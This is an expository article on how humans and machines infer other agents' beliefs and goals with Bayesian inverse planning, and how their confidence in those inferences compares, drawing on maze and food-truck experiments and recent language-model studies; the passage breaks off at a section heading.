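# Machine confidence in inferred beliefs and goals, compared with human confidence

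## How beliefs and goals are inferred from actions

Mental-state inference means working out what someone wants and believes from their actions and their situation. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who leaves his dorm on a Sunday morning, walks to the campus library and finds the door locked. Anyone watching would guess, just from seeing him walk there and try the door, that Harold wants a book, thinks the library has it, and wrongly thinks the library opens on Sundays.

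Some AI systems now make the same kind of guess and attach a probability to each, such as 0.8 that Harold came to borrow a book. Many calculate these probabilities with a method that cognitive scientists developed to describe how human onlookers make such guesses.

The agent is the person or animated figure who acts, and the observer is the person or machine that watches and infers. A goal is a state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about. A desire is how much the agent wants something. Harold, for example, may want his book badly or only mildly. A belief is what the agent thinks is true. It can be firm or weak, and it can be false. The observer's confidence is the probability or rating the observer gives to a hypothesis about the agent's goals, desires or beliefs.

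Many combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. Baker and colleagues point out that Harold, crossing campus to the library, might be almost sure it is closed but need a book badly enough to try anyway. That explanation is more plausible if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he arrives after hours holding a book due back tomorrow, he may well know that the door is locked and be heading for the night drop box. A strong desire and a weak belief can lead to the same action as a weak desire and a firm belief, so an observer can only say which combinations are more probable.

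### Running a plan backwards

Planning starts from goals and beliefs and ends in actions. In inverse planning, an observer works backward from someone's actions to the goals and beliefs that would have made them sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to vision, in which the brain has to recover a scene from the image the eye receives. Inverse planning relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett described as a principle of rationality, the expectation that agents will tend to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Experiments suggest that infants have a simple version of this expectation before their first birthday.

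The observer begins by listing hypotheses. In another everyday case from the 2009 paper, a woman walking down the street pauses, turns and runs in the opposite direction. She may be taking an erratic path to the place she was always going. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. These explanations make up the hypothesis set. A goal missing from the set gets no probability, however well it would explain the run. Each hypothesis in the set has a prior, which is its probability before the observer takes the actions into account. A mailbox at the spot where she turned would raise the prior of the errand hypothesis.

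Next the observer estimates how likely the observed action would be under each hypothesis. Statisticians call this number the likelihood. An action is informative only to the extent that its likelihood differs between hypotheses. For example, a step that lies on the shortest route to both the library and the gym doesn't help the observer tell which of them is the goal.

Bayes' rule then combines the two ingredients. In words, the probability of a goal after the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given that goal, multiplied by the prior probability of the goal. In symbols:

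P(g | a, s) = P(a | g, s) × P(g | s) / Σ P(a | g′, s) × P(g′ | s)

Here g is a goal, a the observed actions and s the situation. The sum runs over every goal g′ in the hypothesis set, so that the probabilities of the goals add up to one. The left side is the posterior, which in this framework is the observer's confidence. If the agent's goal stays the same, the posterior after one action becomes the prior for the next, so confidence can rise or fall with each action.

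### The rationality parameter

To fill in the likelihood, the observer has to assume something about how well agents choose. Were agents perfect, a single misstep would rule out the true goal for good. Were they random, no action would reveal anything. The usual assumption lies in between: agents choose better actions more often, in proportion to the exponentiated value of each action. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives it in the standard form:

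P(a | g, s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s when the goal is g. In a maze where each step carries a small penalty until the agent arrives, actions that leave a shorter path to the goal have higher value. The sum is over all the actions available to the agent in s. When β, the rationality parameter, is zero, the agent picks at random. As β increases, the agent becomes more likely to pick the best action, and in the limit it always does.

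Suppose an agent can step toward A or toward B, and the step toward its actual goal is worth one unit more than the other step. With β at 0.5, an agent that wants A steps toward A with probability 0.62, and an agent that wants B does so with probability 0.38. With equal priors, one step toward A gives A a posterior of 0.62. With β at 2.5, the two probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08, so the same step gives A a posterior of 0.92. A second step toward A raises the posterior to 0.73 when β is 0.5 and to 0.99 when β is 2.5.

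Both observers have watched the same steps, started from the same priors and applied the same rule, so they differ only in the β they assume for the agent. Each step toward A multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(β), which is about 1.6 for the cautious observer (β = 0.5) and 12 for the bold one (β = 2.5). The cautious observer therefore needs five steps to become as sure as the bold one is after one. If the goals have unequal priors, the two observers can favour different goals. For example, if A starts at a probability of 0.2, one step toward it raises that to 0.29 for the cautious observer and 0.75 for the bold one.

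Whether an observer's confidence is justified depends on how the agents actually behave. If agents want A and B equally often and act as β = 0.5 describes, they step toward their true goal 62% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 2.5 will be 92% confident in each inference but right only 62% of the time. Observers can also be underconfident. One who assumes β = 0.5 when agents act as β = 2.5 describes will be 62% confident and right 92% of the time.

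Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version of this for machines that learn what a person wants from the person's choices. They measure the machine's confidence by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the hypotheses and zero when one is certain. In the example with A and B, entropy starts at 1 bit, and one step lowers it to 0.96 bits when β is 0.5 and to 0.39 bits when β is 2.5. They show that the posterior concentrates on fewer hypotheses as the assumed β rises, and that when the person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the person's true goal falls exponentially with β. A machine that overestimates people's rationality therefore treats their mistakes as evidence of what they want. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when no good estimate of β exists.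 This guards against too much confidence in the wrong goal, but it does not make the machine's probabilities accurate.

In psychological studies, β comes mostly from onlookers' ratings. Baker and colleagues chose the values that brought their models closest to people's judgments, and in the 2009 paper the best values ranged from 0.5 to 5, depending on the task and the model. A β chosen this way describes the agent that people seem to have in mind, which may differ from the actual agent. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate β from the agent's own behaviour. They give a person a known objective, observe how well the person pursues it, and use that estimate when the objective is unknown. A third approach is to set β in advance. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) kept one preset value across four experiments, with no fitting to human behaviour.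 β is hard to compare across studies because it multiplies the value of an action and so depends on the units of that value.

The fitted β also depends on which hypotheses the model allows. In the first of the 2009 experiments, a model that allowed the agent only one fixed goal matched people's judgments best with β at 0.5, while a model in which goals could change matched best at 2.0. An observer who can imagine only one unchanging destination for the woman in the street has to treat her turn as noise, which requires a low β. If the observer can also suppose that she changed her mind, the same run looks sensible.

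What an observer can infer from an action also depends on what else the agent could have done. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, consider two people who share one burrito. Observers tend to conclude that the two are close. But if the seller had run out of food, sharing may simply have been the best way for both to eat, and it reveals much less about how close they are. Experimenters usually fix the available actions in advance, but in ordinary life the observer has to work them out.

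A rule that describes rationality with a single number treats every mistake as random, but real mistakes often aren't. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds other kinds of error, such as confusing the goal with a similar one or taking an action that wasn't part of the plan. Beginners' choices also improve with practice, which is why Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but argues that inferring people's values accurately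 requires richer models of how they decide.

These objections seem valid but limited, and modellers still use the rule. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β to behaviour improved the inferences even when the simulated people had systematic biases. The parameter is useful as a rough description of how reliable someone is. Problems arise when a modeller chooses its value out of habit and then trusts the resulting confidence.

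### When the agent cannot see everything

The 2009 models assumed that the agent could see its whole surroundings, so its beliefs matched reality and only its goal had to be inferred. In most situations the agent cannot see everything, and its beliefs must be inferred too. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of someone who opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns around. This would be pointless if the person already knew what was in the room, but it makes sense to an observer who assumes that the person hoped to find something there and did not.

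Partial observability is the name for situations in which the agent cannot see everything relevant, so that its beliefs may be incomplete or false. Inverse planning can handle them, but the hypotheses have to change. Each one now pairs a goal with a belief, and Bayes' rule applies to the pairs:

P(b, g | a, s) ∝ P(a | b, g, s) × P(b, g | s)

The letter b stands for the agent's belief, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Value now depends on what the agent believes about the world. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for instance, calculates the cost of a plan from the state the agent believes it is in. Baker and colleagues, whose 2017 experiments followed a hungry student looking for a food truck, also model how the belief forms. They work out what the agent can see from its position and how it should revise its earlier belief as a result. They then use the revised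 belief and the agent's desires to work out what it will probably do next.

An observer has to infer goals and beliefs together, because the probability of an action depends on both. If Harold wants to borrow a book, for example, how likely he is to walk to the library depends on whether he thinks it is open.

Learning what Harold wants can change how confident an observer should be about what he believes, even when his walk is the same. In an example with made-up numbers, the observer considers two possible desires, borrowing a book and returning one through the drop box, and two possible beliefs, that the library is open and that it is closed. Each of the four desire-belief pairs starts with a probability of 0.25. The walk has a probability of 0.1 if Harold wants to borrow a book and believes the library is closed, and 0.9 under each of the other pairs. After seeing the walk, the observer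 has a confidence of 0.64 that Harold believes the library is open. If the observer then notices that Harold's hands are empty, which rules out a return, this confidence rises to 0.90. If Harold were instead carrying a book due tomorrow, and this ruled out borrowing, it would fall to 0.50.

An observer who ignores the link between beliefs and desires can also seriously misjudge what an agent wants. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe in a neighbourhood where a noodle shop is closed. One explanation is that the agent wanted noodles and expected the shop to be open. If the agent did not expect it to be open, the route is no evidence either way about whether the agent likes noodles. An observer who assumes the agent knew about the closure will never consider the noodle explanation.

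Inferring beliefs and goals together takes a lot of computation. The number of pairs to consider is the number of goals multiplied by the number of beliefs, and finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete information is intractable in general, so researchers rely on small worlds or approximations. In Baker and colleagues' account, people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other, but people need not weigh every pair at once and may take shortcuts.

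### Machines as observers

Bayes' rule applies to both human and machine observers. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes the Bayesian approach as the mainstream way of handling uncertainty when machines reason about minds. *Who Knows What* (2026) finds this approach particularly relevant when an agent acts rationally on a false belief.

Many recent systems use a language model for part of the inference. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Users can describe a scene to it and ask what the person in the scene wants or believes, and how probable each answer is. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a language model within inverse planning to estimate the probabilities that go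 into Bayes' rule. They report that the resulting confidence is human-like.

A machine's confidence in the beliefs and goals it infers can be assessed in two separate ways. One is to compare it with the confidence of people who watch the same scene. The other is to check whether it is warranted, meaning that the agent actually holds about nine in ten of the beliefs and goals to which the machine gives a probability of 0.9.

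## Whose uncertainty a confidence rating expresses

An observer watches Harold walk to the library and is asked whether Harold thinks it is open. If the observer says "fifty-fifty", they may have no idea what Harold thinks, or they may be quite sure that Harold himself is uncertain. Anyone who compares a machine's confidence with people's has to know whose uncertainty each rating expresses.

Harold's degree of belief is how strongly he thinks the library is open, while the observer's confidence is how sure the observer is about what Harold believes. An observer who has just heard Harold say that the library might be open can be almost certain that Harold is unsure. An observer who knows that Harold looked up the opening hours, but not what they were, can be almost certain that he has a firm belief without knowing whether he thinks the library is open or closed.

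Two other kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse with these. When several observers rate the same scene, their answers can vary widely even if every observer is sure. An observer may also doubt whether the list of hypotheses includes the right one. For example, Harold may be meeting a friend on the library steps and have given no thought to whether the building is open.

### A mean rating of 0.5

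The food-truck study by Baker and colleagues is a hard case. An animated student looks for lunch on a campus where a building hides one parking spot, and people rate what the student believed was parked there. Suppose the mean rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 for the Lebanese truck (L) and 0.5 for the Mexican truck (M).

The same mean rating could arise in three ways. Every observer may be sure that the student was undecided. Every observer may be convinced that the student had a firm belief but unable to tell whether it was L or M. Or the observers may be split, with half answering 1 for L and the other half answering 0.

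Baker and colleagues imagine a window in the building that the student could look through but not climb through. Their model predicts that the student would sometimes go to the window first, if it is closer than the way around. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how sure the student already is.

Some made-up numbers show this. The student wants L, has no interest in M, and can always eat at a Korean truck nearby, which is worth 5 units after the cost of walking. Reaching L is worth 8. Walking around the building in vain and coming back to the Korean truck leaves only 1. A look through the window costs 1. If p is the student's degree of belief that L is there, the three plans have these expected values:

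- go straight to the Korean truck: 5
- walk around the building: 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p
- look through the window first: 8p + 5(1 − p) − 1 = 4 + 3p

For an undecided student, with p at 0.5, going straight to the Korean truck is worth 5, walking around without looking is worth 4.5, and looking first is worth 5.5, so looking first is best. For a student who is sure of L, the values in the same order are 5, 8 and 7, so walking around without looking is best. For a student who is sure of M, they are 5, 1 and 4, so going straight to the Korean truck is best. Looking first is best only when p is between one third and three quarters.

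Observers who think the student is undecided should therefore expect the student to stop at the window. Torn observers and members of a split group should both expect the student to ignore it. A torn observer can't say which way the student will go, and so would want to see another step before betting on the outcome. Each member of a split group is sure of the direction and would see no need to wait, although at least half of the group is wrong.

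The spread of the ratings can show that a group is split. Baker and colleagues averaged the answers of 16 people and plotted standard errors, which measure how precisely a sample estimates a mean. The standard error would be zero if all 16 people answered 0.5, but about 0.13 if eight answered 1 and eight answered 0. However, the spread doesn't distinguish undecided students from torn observers, because everyone answers 0.5 in both cases.

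*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 language models with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of how people turn words such as "likely" into numbers from 0 to 100. Earlier research found that some people put "possible" near 0 and others put it near 50, so the human mean of about 37 describes neither group. The language models averaged about 51, which would count as a 14-point error against that mean but is close to what many people say.

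### Expected degree of belief and yes-or-no belief

The Bayesian model in the food-truck study reports the expected value of the student's degree of belief. Each belief in its hypothesis set is a whole probability distribution over what might be in the hidden spot. One hypothesis might be that the student gives L a probability of 0.9, and another that the student gives L and M 0.5 each. The model works out how probable each of these beliefs is after the observed walk, and then averages:

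E[b(L)] = Σ P(b | a, s) × b(L)

Here b is a possible belief, b(L) is the probability that a student with that belief gives to L, and P(b | a, s) is the observer's posterior for that belief, summed over everything the student might want. The average combines the observer's uncertainty with the student's. It is 0.5 if the observer is sure that b(L) is 0.5, and also if the observer gives equal probability to a student with b(L) at 1 and a student with b(L) at 0. The reported average doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the full posterior does, since its entropy over beliefs is zero in the first and 1 bit in the second.

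Participants also rated the student's degree of belief, on a 7-point scale, so they and the model were answering the same question. However, a participant who was torn about what the student believed had no obvious way to say so. That person would naturally choose the middle of the scale, as would someone who thought the student was unsure.

Other systems work with a list of yes-or-no beliefs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate AutoToM with a story about Kavya, a florist who has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange a bouquet. The two hypotheses are that Kavya believes the roses are fresh and that she believes they are damaged. AutoToM's initial model leaves out what she does and wants, and it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.50. This number reflects the system's uncertainty rather than Kavya's, since neither hypothesis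 describes her as undecided. The system doesn't yet have enough information, so it next adds her action and her goal to the model.

A yes-or-no belief can also be defined by a threshold. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) models how people judge sentences about the beliefs of a player who searches boxes for keys. In the model, the player believes something if the player's own probability for it is at least 0.75, a threshold fitted to human ratings. The player is uncertain between two possibilities if both have a probability below 0.70. The observer's confidence in such a sentence is the total posterior probability the observer assigns to the possible player beliefs that would make it true.

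Applied to the student and the trucks, these definitions give different numbers for observers whose mean rating was the same:

| Each observer's answer | All sure the student was undecided | All torn between "sure of L" and "sure of M" | Split into two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected degree of belief in L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in one camp, 0 in the other |
| Probability that the student believed it was L | 0 | 0.5 | 1 in one camp, 0 in the other |
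| Probability that the student was uncertain between L and M | 1 | 0 | 0 in both camps |

The bottom row is the most useful for predicting a stop at the window. An observer who reports it alongside the expected degree of belief largely removes the ambiguity.

The expected degree of belief and the probability of a yes-or-no belief are equal when every belief in the hypothesis set is all or nothing. The student's degree of belief in L is then either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the total probability of the beliefs in which it is 1. If every belief puts L within 0.05 of 0 or 1, the two numbers differ by at most 0.05. The difference can be much larger when the beliefs are intermediate. If the observer is sure that the student gives L a probability of 0.7, the expected degree of belief is 0.7, but with a threshold of 0.75 the probability that the student believes it is L is 0.

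They coincide in an earlier experiment. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) assumed that the player knows exactly where every key is, so the player's beliefs are always firm and true, and only the observer is uncertain. The midpoint of the rating scale was labeled "Equally Likely to be True or False", so the ratings expressed the observer's confidence in a sentence about the player, not how sure the player was.

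Even then, 0.5 can mean that the observer has seen no evidence. If L, M and an empty spot start out equally probable, an observer who has seen nothing should give a belief in L a probability of one third. In both of the studies of the key-searching player, however, the researchers got their main results by supposing that people rate each sentence as if it had started with an even chance of being true. The score is then

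P(a | true) / (P(a | true) + P(a | false))

where P(a | true) is the probability of the observed actions if the sentence is true. Without evidence this comes to 0.5, however many alternatives there are. So even with all-or-nothing beliefs, two numbers are comparable only if they start from the same prior.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

None of these numbers measures doubt about whether the list includes a good explanation, because the probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis explains the behaviour badly.

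Suppose the student walks around the building and sits down on a bench. The observer's list contains only two hypotheses, a belief that L is there and a belief that M is there, and each gives this behaviour a probability of 0.01. With equal priors, each has a posterior of 0.5. Now the observer adds the hypothesis that the student has come to meet a friend, with a prior of 0.1 and an assumed likelihood of 0.5. The new hypothesis has a posterior of 0.85, and the posterior for the belief in L falls to 0.08. The two low likelihoods were already a sign that neither original hypothesis explained the behaviour well, but dividing by their sum removed that sign from the posteriors.

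Baker and colleagues dealt with this problem by hand, leaving five of their 78 scenarios out of the analysis because no rational student would have acted as the student in them did. A system outside the laboratory has to detect such cases itself.

The risk is greater when a language model writes the list. In AutoToM, a language model proposes a small set of hypotheses for each unknown, and the system discards the unlikely ones. It then computes entropy over the rest and favors models of the situation that make entropy low. But entropy can be low even when every hypothesis on the list is poor, because it only measures how clearly one stands out from the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes proposes hypotheses that are irrelevant to the question.

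Gaps can also come from how a model limits the beliefs it considers. To keep the computation manageable, the threshold model of Ying and colleagues builds each possible initial belief by dividing three equal shares of probability among the possible states of the world. If there are only two states, the player's degree of belief in one of them can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the model cannot represent a player who is evenly undecided. It can still produce an expected value of 0.5, but only by averaging over players who lean toward different states.

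### Forecasting how sure someone else is

Some experiments test only how well an observer judges the agent's degree of belief. This is easiest when the agent states it in words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 language models sentences such as one saying that a woman believes it is unlikely that her boss has two pets, and asked for the probability from the speaker's point of view. Seven of the 10 models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

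The models did worse when Belem and colleagues repeated the test with general-knowledge statements, half of them false. Each answer was scored by the percentage of people in the first test who had given the same number for the same expression. The models' score fell by 4.3 points on average, and people's by 0.9. The six best models also gave answers that were 7 points lower, on average, for false statements than for true ones, although the speakers used the same words. The models' own information about the facts affected their estimates of the speakers' confidence. A machine with this fault would underestimate how firmly Harold believes that the library is open if it had information that the library was closed.

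Judging how sure people are is much harder when they don't say so. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, asked language models to forecast this from transcripts of negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and exchanges in which a user books hotels or restaurants. The negotiators had rated their satisfaction with the deal, and the strangers had rated how much they liked each other. For the bookings, outside annotators had estimated the user's satisfaction.

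Sicilia and Alikhani turned each rating into a probability equal to the share of all ratings in the collection that were lower. For example, a caller whose rating of how much they liked the other person was higher than 70% of the ratings would get 0.7. They treated this as the caller's certainty of liking the other person "more than would occur by chance". The language models read the conversation, reasoned step by step and gave a certainty from 1 to 10.

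Sicilia and Alikhani scored the forecasts by explained variance, the percentage by which a forecast's squared error is smaller than that of always guessing the average. The raw forecasts were far worse than guessing the average, with a typical error of 45 percentage points. After the researchers rescaled them using 100 conversations with known answers, the typical error fell to 22 points, and explained variance averaged 1.5% and reached 7.5% at best. Rescaling with about 800 conversations raised the best result to 12.5%.

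When the smaller models each averaged ten answers, mean explained variance was 4.2% for the bookings, 2.0% for the negotiations and 0.5% for the calls between strangers. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that negotiators hide their motives and strangers are polite, while someone booking a hotel has good reason to be open. The calls were hard for people too. After the same kind of rescaling, the callers' own guesses about how much the other person liked them explained only 2.7% of the variance.

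Another task was to forecast the gap between how sure a caller was of being liked and how much the other person liked them. No language model's forecasts beat guessing the average, even after rescaling. The task requires two estimates, one of the caller's confidence and one of the other person's feelings, and Sicilia and Alikhani suspect that the errors add up.

These models all date from mid-2024 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The low human score will probably stay relevant longer, since it suggests that the transcripts and ratings contain only a faint signal. The target the language models had to forecast also mixes uncertainty with strength of feeling, because a caller who is entirely sure of liking the other person a moderate amount gets a middling probability, just like a caller who can't decide.

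Graded forecasts still improved accuracy in a side test on the negotiations, in which Sicilia and Alikhani asked two models whether both sides had ended up satisfied. The smaller model, Llama 3 8B, was right 60.5% of the time when it answered yes or no directly. Its accuracy rose to 65.5% when it estimated how certain the speakers were and the researchers counted any estimate above 5 out of 10 as a yes. For the larger Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.5%.

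## What the maze and food-truck experiments measured

The classic human ratings come from three maze experiments published in 2009 and two food-truck experiments published in 2017. In each, people looked at the path of a simple figure and gave graded answers, which the researchers averaged and compared with the output of inverse planning models. The questions and the method of converting answers into probabilities differed between experiments, and both affect what can be inferred about confidence from the results.

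### Aliens in a maze

In the first maze experiment, Baker and colleagues told 16 people that they would watch videos of intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each alien appeared as a small circle on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, and it left a trail so that participants didn't have to remember its path. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. A was always in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, but C's position varied. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some displays it had a gap.

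Each of the 99 displays paused partway along the path, for example after 3, 7 or 11 steps. Participants picked the goal they thought most likely, then rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale from "Equally likely" through "Half as likely" to "Extremely unlikely".

To turn these answers into something like a posterior, Baker and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one, averaged them across people and rescaled again. If someone rated A most likely, B half as likely and C impossible, their ratings would become roughly 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This puts people and models on the same scale, but it hides any doubt a participant had about the whole list of goals.

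The researchers tested four models, which differ in the goals they allow:

- The fixed-goal model (M1) assumes that the alien heads for one place until it arrives.
- The changing-goal model (M2) adds a probability that the alien switches goals after any step.
- The subgoal model (M3) allows the alien to pass through some other place on the way to its final goal.
- The heuristic (H) looks only at the latest step and favours whichever goal that step approached. It is equivalent to a changing-goal model in which the alien picks a new goal at every step.

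The second and third experiments used the same kind of maze. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and then a red cross marking an earlier point on it. They rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at the cross. In the third, 23 people watched an alien walk to a marked goal, up to four times from different starting points. After each walk, they judged whether it would take a direct route or a detour from a new starting point. A viewer who had inferred a subgoal would expect the detour. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely path 1") to 9 ("Definitely path 2"), with 5 meaning that both were equally likely.

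The researchers fitted β and the models' other free parameters to the ratings. To keep flexible models from gaining an unfair advantage, they repeatedly fitted the parameters to a random part of the data and measured the correlation with people on the rest. A correlation of 1 means that the model's values rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 means that there is no such relation. The averages were:

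| Model | Experiment 1: goal at the pause | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The scores in the first experiment are all high because the four models agree on most displays. The differences come mainly from a few displays in which the wall had a gap. In one of them, the alien walked around the wall and then took steps that suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equal because it ignored the earlier part of the path. When the alien then stepped clearly toward B, people switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A. The changing-goal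 model agreed with people at both points.

In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models failed because they explain a whole path by one unchanging plan. They therefore give the same answer for every point along the path, while people's answers changed from point to point. In the third, the fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model could explain a detour only as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes of goal instead of the same detour again.

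No single model matched people best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using anyone's ratings. In each experiment, the model that explained the movements best also matched people best. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer which kinds of goal are worth considering from the behaviour they have seen so far. A machine limited to a set of hypotheses fixed in advance can't do this, and its agreement with people in one kind of scene may not carry over to another.

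### How sure the maze watchers were

People were unsure at the start of a path and grew more confident as it went on. When the wall was solid, the way around it was close to the shortest route to both A and B, so people gave the two goals similar probabilities until the alien was past the wall. A single step was then enough for them to tell which goal it was heading for. When the wall had a gap and the alien did not use it, people lowered B's probability much earlier, and the drop was clear by the seventh step. The changing-goal model's estimates closely matched these shifts.

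People were less sure overall in the second experiment, and the changing-goal model could match this only with different parameters. Its best β fell from 2.0 to 0.5, and its probability of a goal change rose from 0.25 to 0.65. The researchers offer two explanations for the lower β. The instructions said that scientists "are not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have led people to expect erratic aliens. People may also have found it harder to judge an earlier moment, which would have left them less sure of their answers.

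If the second explanation is right, β partly measured how hard the observers found the task, although it is supposed to describe the agent. Either way, the model did not predict the drop in confidence between the two experiments, because the researchers refitted it to the new ratings. Its success within each experiment is better evidence, because one set of parameters had to account for every display, including those where people hesitated.

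The fit is also weak evidence for any particular β. In a technical appendix to the maze study, Baker and colleagues report trying 200 parameter combinations for the changing-goal model in the first experiment, with β between 0.5 and 5, and all of them correlated with people's ratings above 0.9. Yet an action worth one unit more under one goal than under another can multiply the odds of the first goal by about 1.6 when β is 0.5 and by about 148 when β is 5. Models with very different levels of confidence could therefore correlate with people's ratings almost equally well.

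The third experiment is even weaker evidence about the level of confidence. The model's output there was the logarithm of the odds between the two routes. Baker and colleagues expressed each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, then mapped the results onto the nine-point scale. This removes any factor that multiplies all the values. A second model whose log odds were all ten times as large would give odds of 1,024 to 1 where the first gave 2 to 1, yet its correlation with people's ratings would be the same. The subgoal model's correlation of 0.96 therefore shows that it ordered and spaced the scenes much as people did, but not whether its confidence matched theirs.

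### The student who turns back

Unlike the aliens, the student in the food-truck study cannot see everything. In one scene, the Korean truck (K) is in plain view in the near parking spot. The far spot, the only other one on campus, is hidden from the student and may hold the Lebanese truck (L), the Mexican truck (M) or nothing. The student walks past K and around the building, sees L in the far spot, turns back and eats at K.

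People who watched this judged that the student liked M best, K second and L least, and had set out thinking that M was probably behind the building. Baker and colleagues stress that the favourite truck never appears in the scene. A rule that takes the student's destination to be the goal would pick K.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if the student never makes mistakes and doesn't mind walking. The three trucks can be ranked in six ways. If all six are equally probable at first, M is the favourite with probability one third. Walking past K rules out the two rankings with K on top, which raises M to one half. Turning away from L to eat at K rules out every ranking that places L above K, leaving only the one with M first, K second and L third. In the actual model, the student can make mistakes and each step carries a small penalty, so the conclusions are less certain, but confidence in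 M also grows at each stage.

Sixteen people in Experiment 1 rated variations on this scene that differed in the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and whether there was a truck in the far spot. After each animation, they used 7-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and how strongly the student had believed, before setting off, that the hidden spot held L, M or nothing. In the main analysis, which covers 73 scenarios, the cross-validated correlation between the model and the mean ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The value of β, fitted to the ratings, was 2.5.

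An earlier article by Baker and colleagues, from 2011, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that the researchers normalised the belief ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 but does not give the formula, which affects how confident people seem. Suppose someone gives M the highest rating, 7, and gives L and "nothing" the lowest, 1. Dividing each rating by the total turns M's rating into 0.78, while subtracting 1 from each rating first turns it into 1. Compared with the human figure, a machine's 0.95 could therefore seem overconfident or slightly underconfident, depending on the formula.

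The best β in the 2011 analysis was 1.0, with correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. These correlations are almost the same as the later ones, although the two values of β may not be on the same scale and the two analyses covered different sets of scenarios. Baker and colleagues say their parameter fits "are not meant to be precise".

The correlation may be lower for beliefs because movement shows them less directly than it shows desires. A hand moving toward a glass shows that someone wants a drink, as the 2011 article points out, but not what the person thinks is in the glass. Belief ratings also depended more on the details of the scene. The researchers sorted the 73 scenarios into seven types, according to what the student did and which trucks were there. Desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and after controlling for type, they had no detectable relation to the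 model's predictions (a partial correlation of 0.07). The partial correlation for beliefs was 0.28. The 0.91 correlation for desires therefore reflects agreement about the seven types more than about the individual scenarios.

### Finding carts by watching someone look for them

Participants in Experiment 2 had the reverse task: they knew what the agent wanted and had to infer what it had seen. Three food carts, Afghani (A), Burmese (B) and Colombian (C), stood in the north, west and east spots of a building, in an unknown order. The agent liked A best and C least, and searched until it found the best open cart. A and B could each be open or closed, while C was always open. The six possible arrangements and four combinations of open and closed carts make 24 possible worlds.

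The analysis included 176 people recruited online. For each of 19 paths, they rated how likely each of the six arrangements was, from 0 ("definitely not") through 5 ("maybe") to 10 ("definitely"). In one path, the agent looks in the north spot, then in the west spot, and goes back to eat in the north. Only one arrangement explains this path. The north spot holds B, which the agent passed up in the hope of finding A. The west spot holds A, but it is closed. C is in the east, which the agent has no reason to visit. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the model's inference was the same.

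Across the 114 judgments (six arrangements for each of 19 paths), the correlation was again 0.91, this time with β at 1.5. These ratings reflect the participants' own uncertainty more directly than the belief ratings in Experiment 1, but they are about where the carts are, and the agent's beliefs are only a step in the reasoning.

### The reduced models and the motion heuristic

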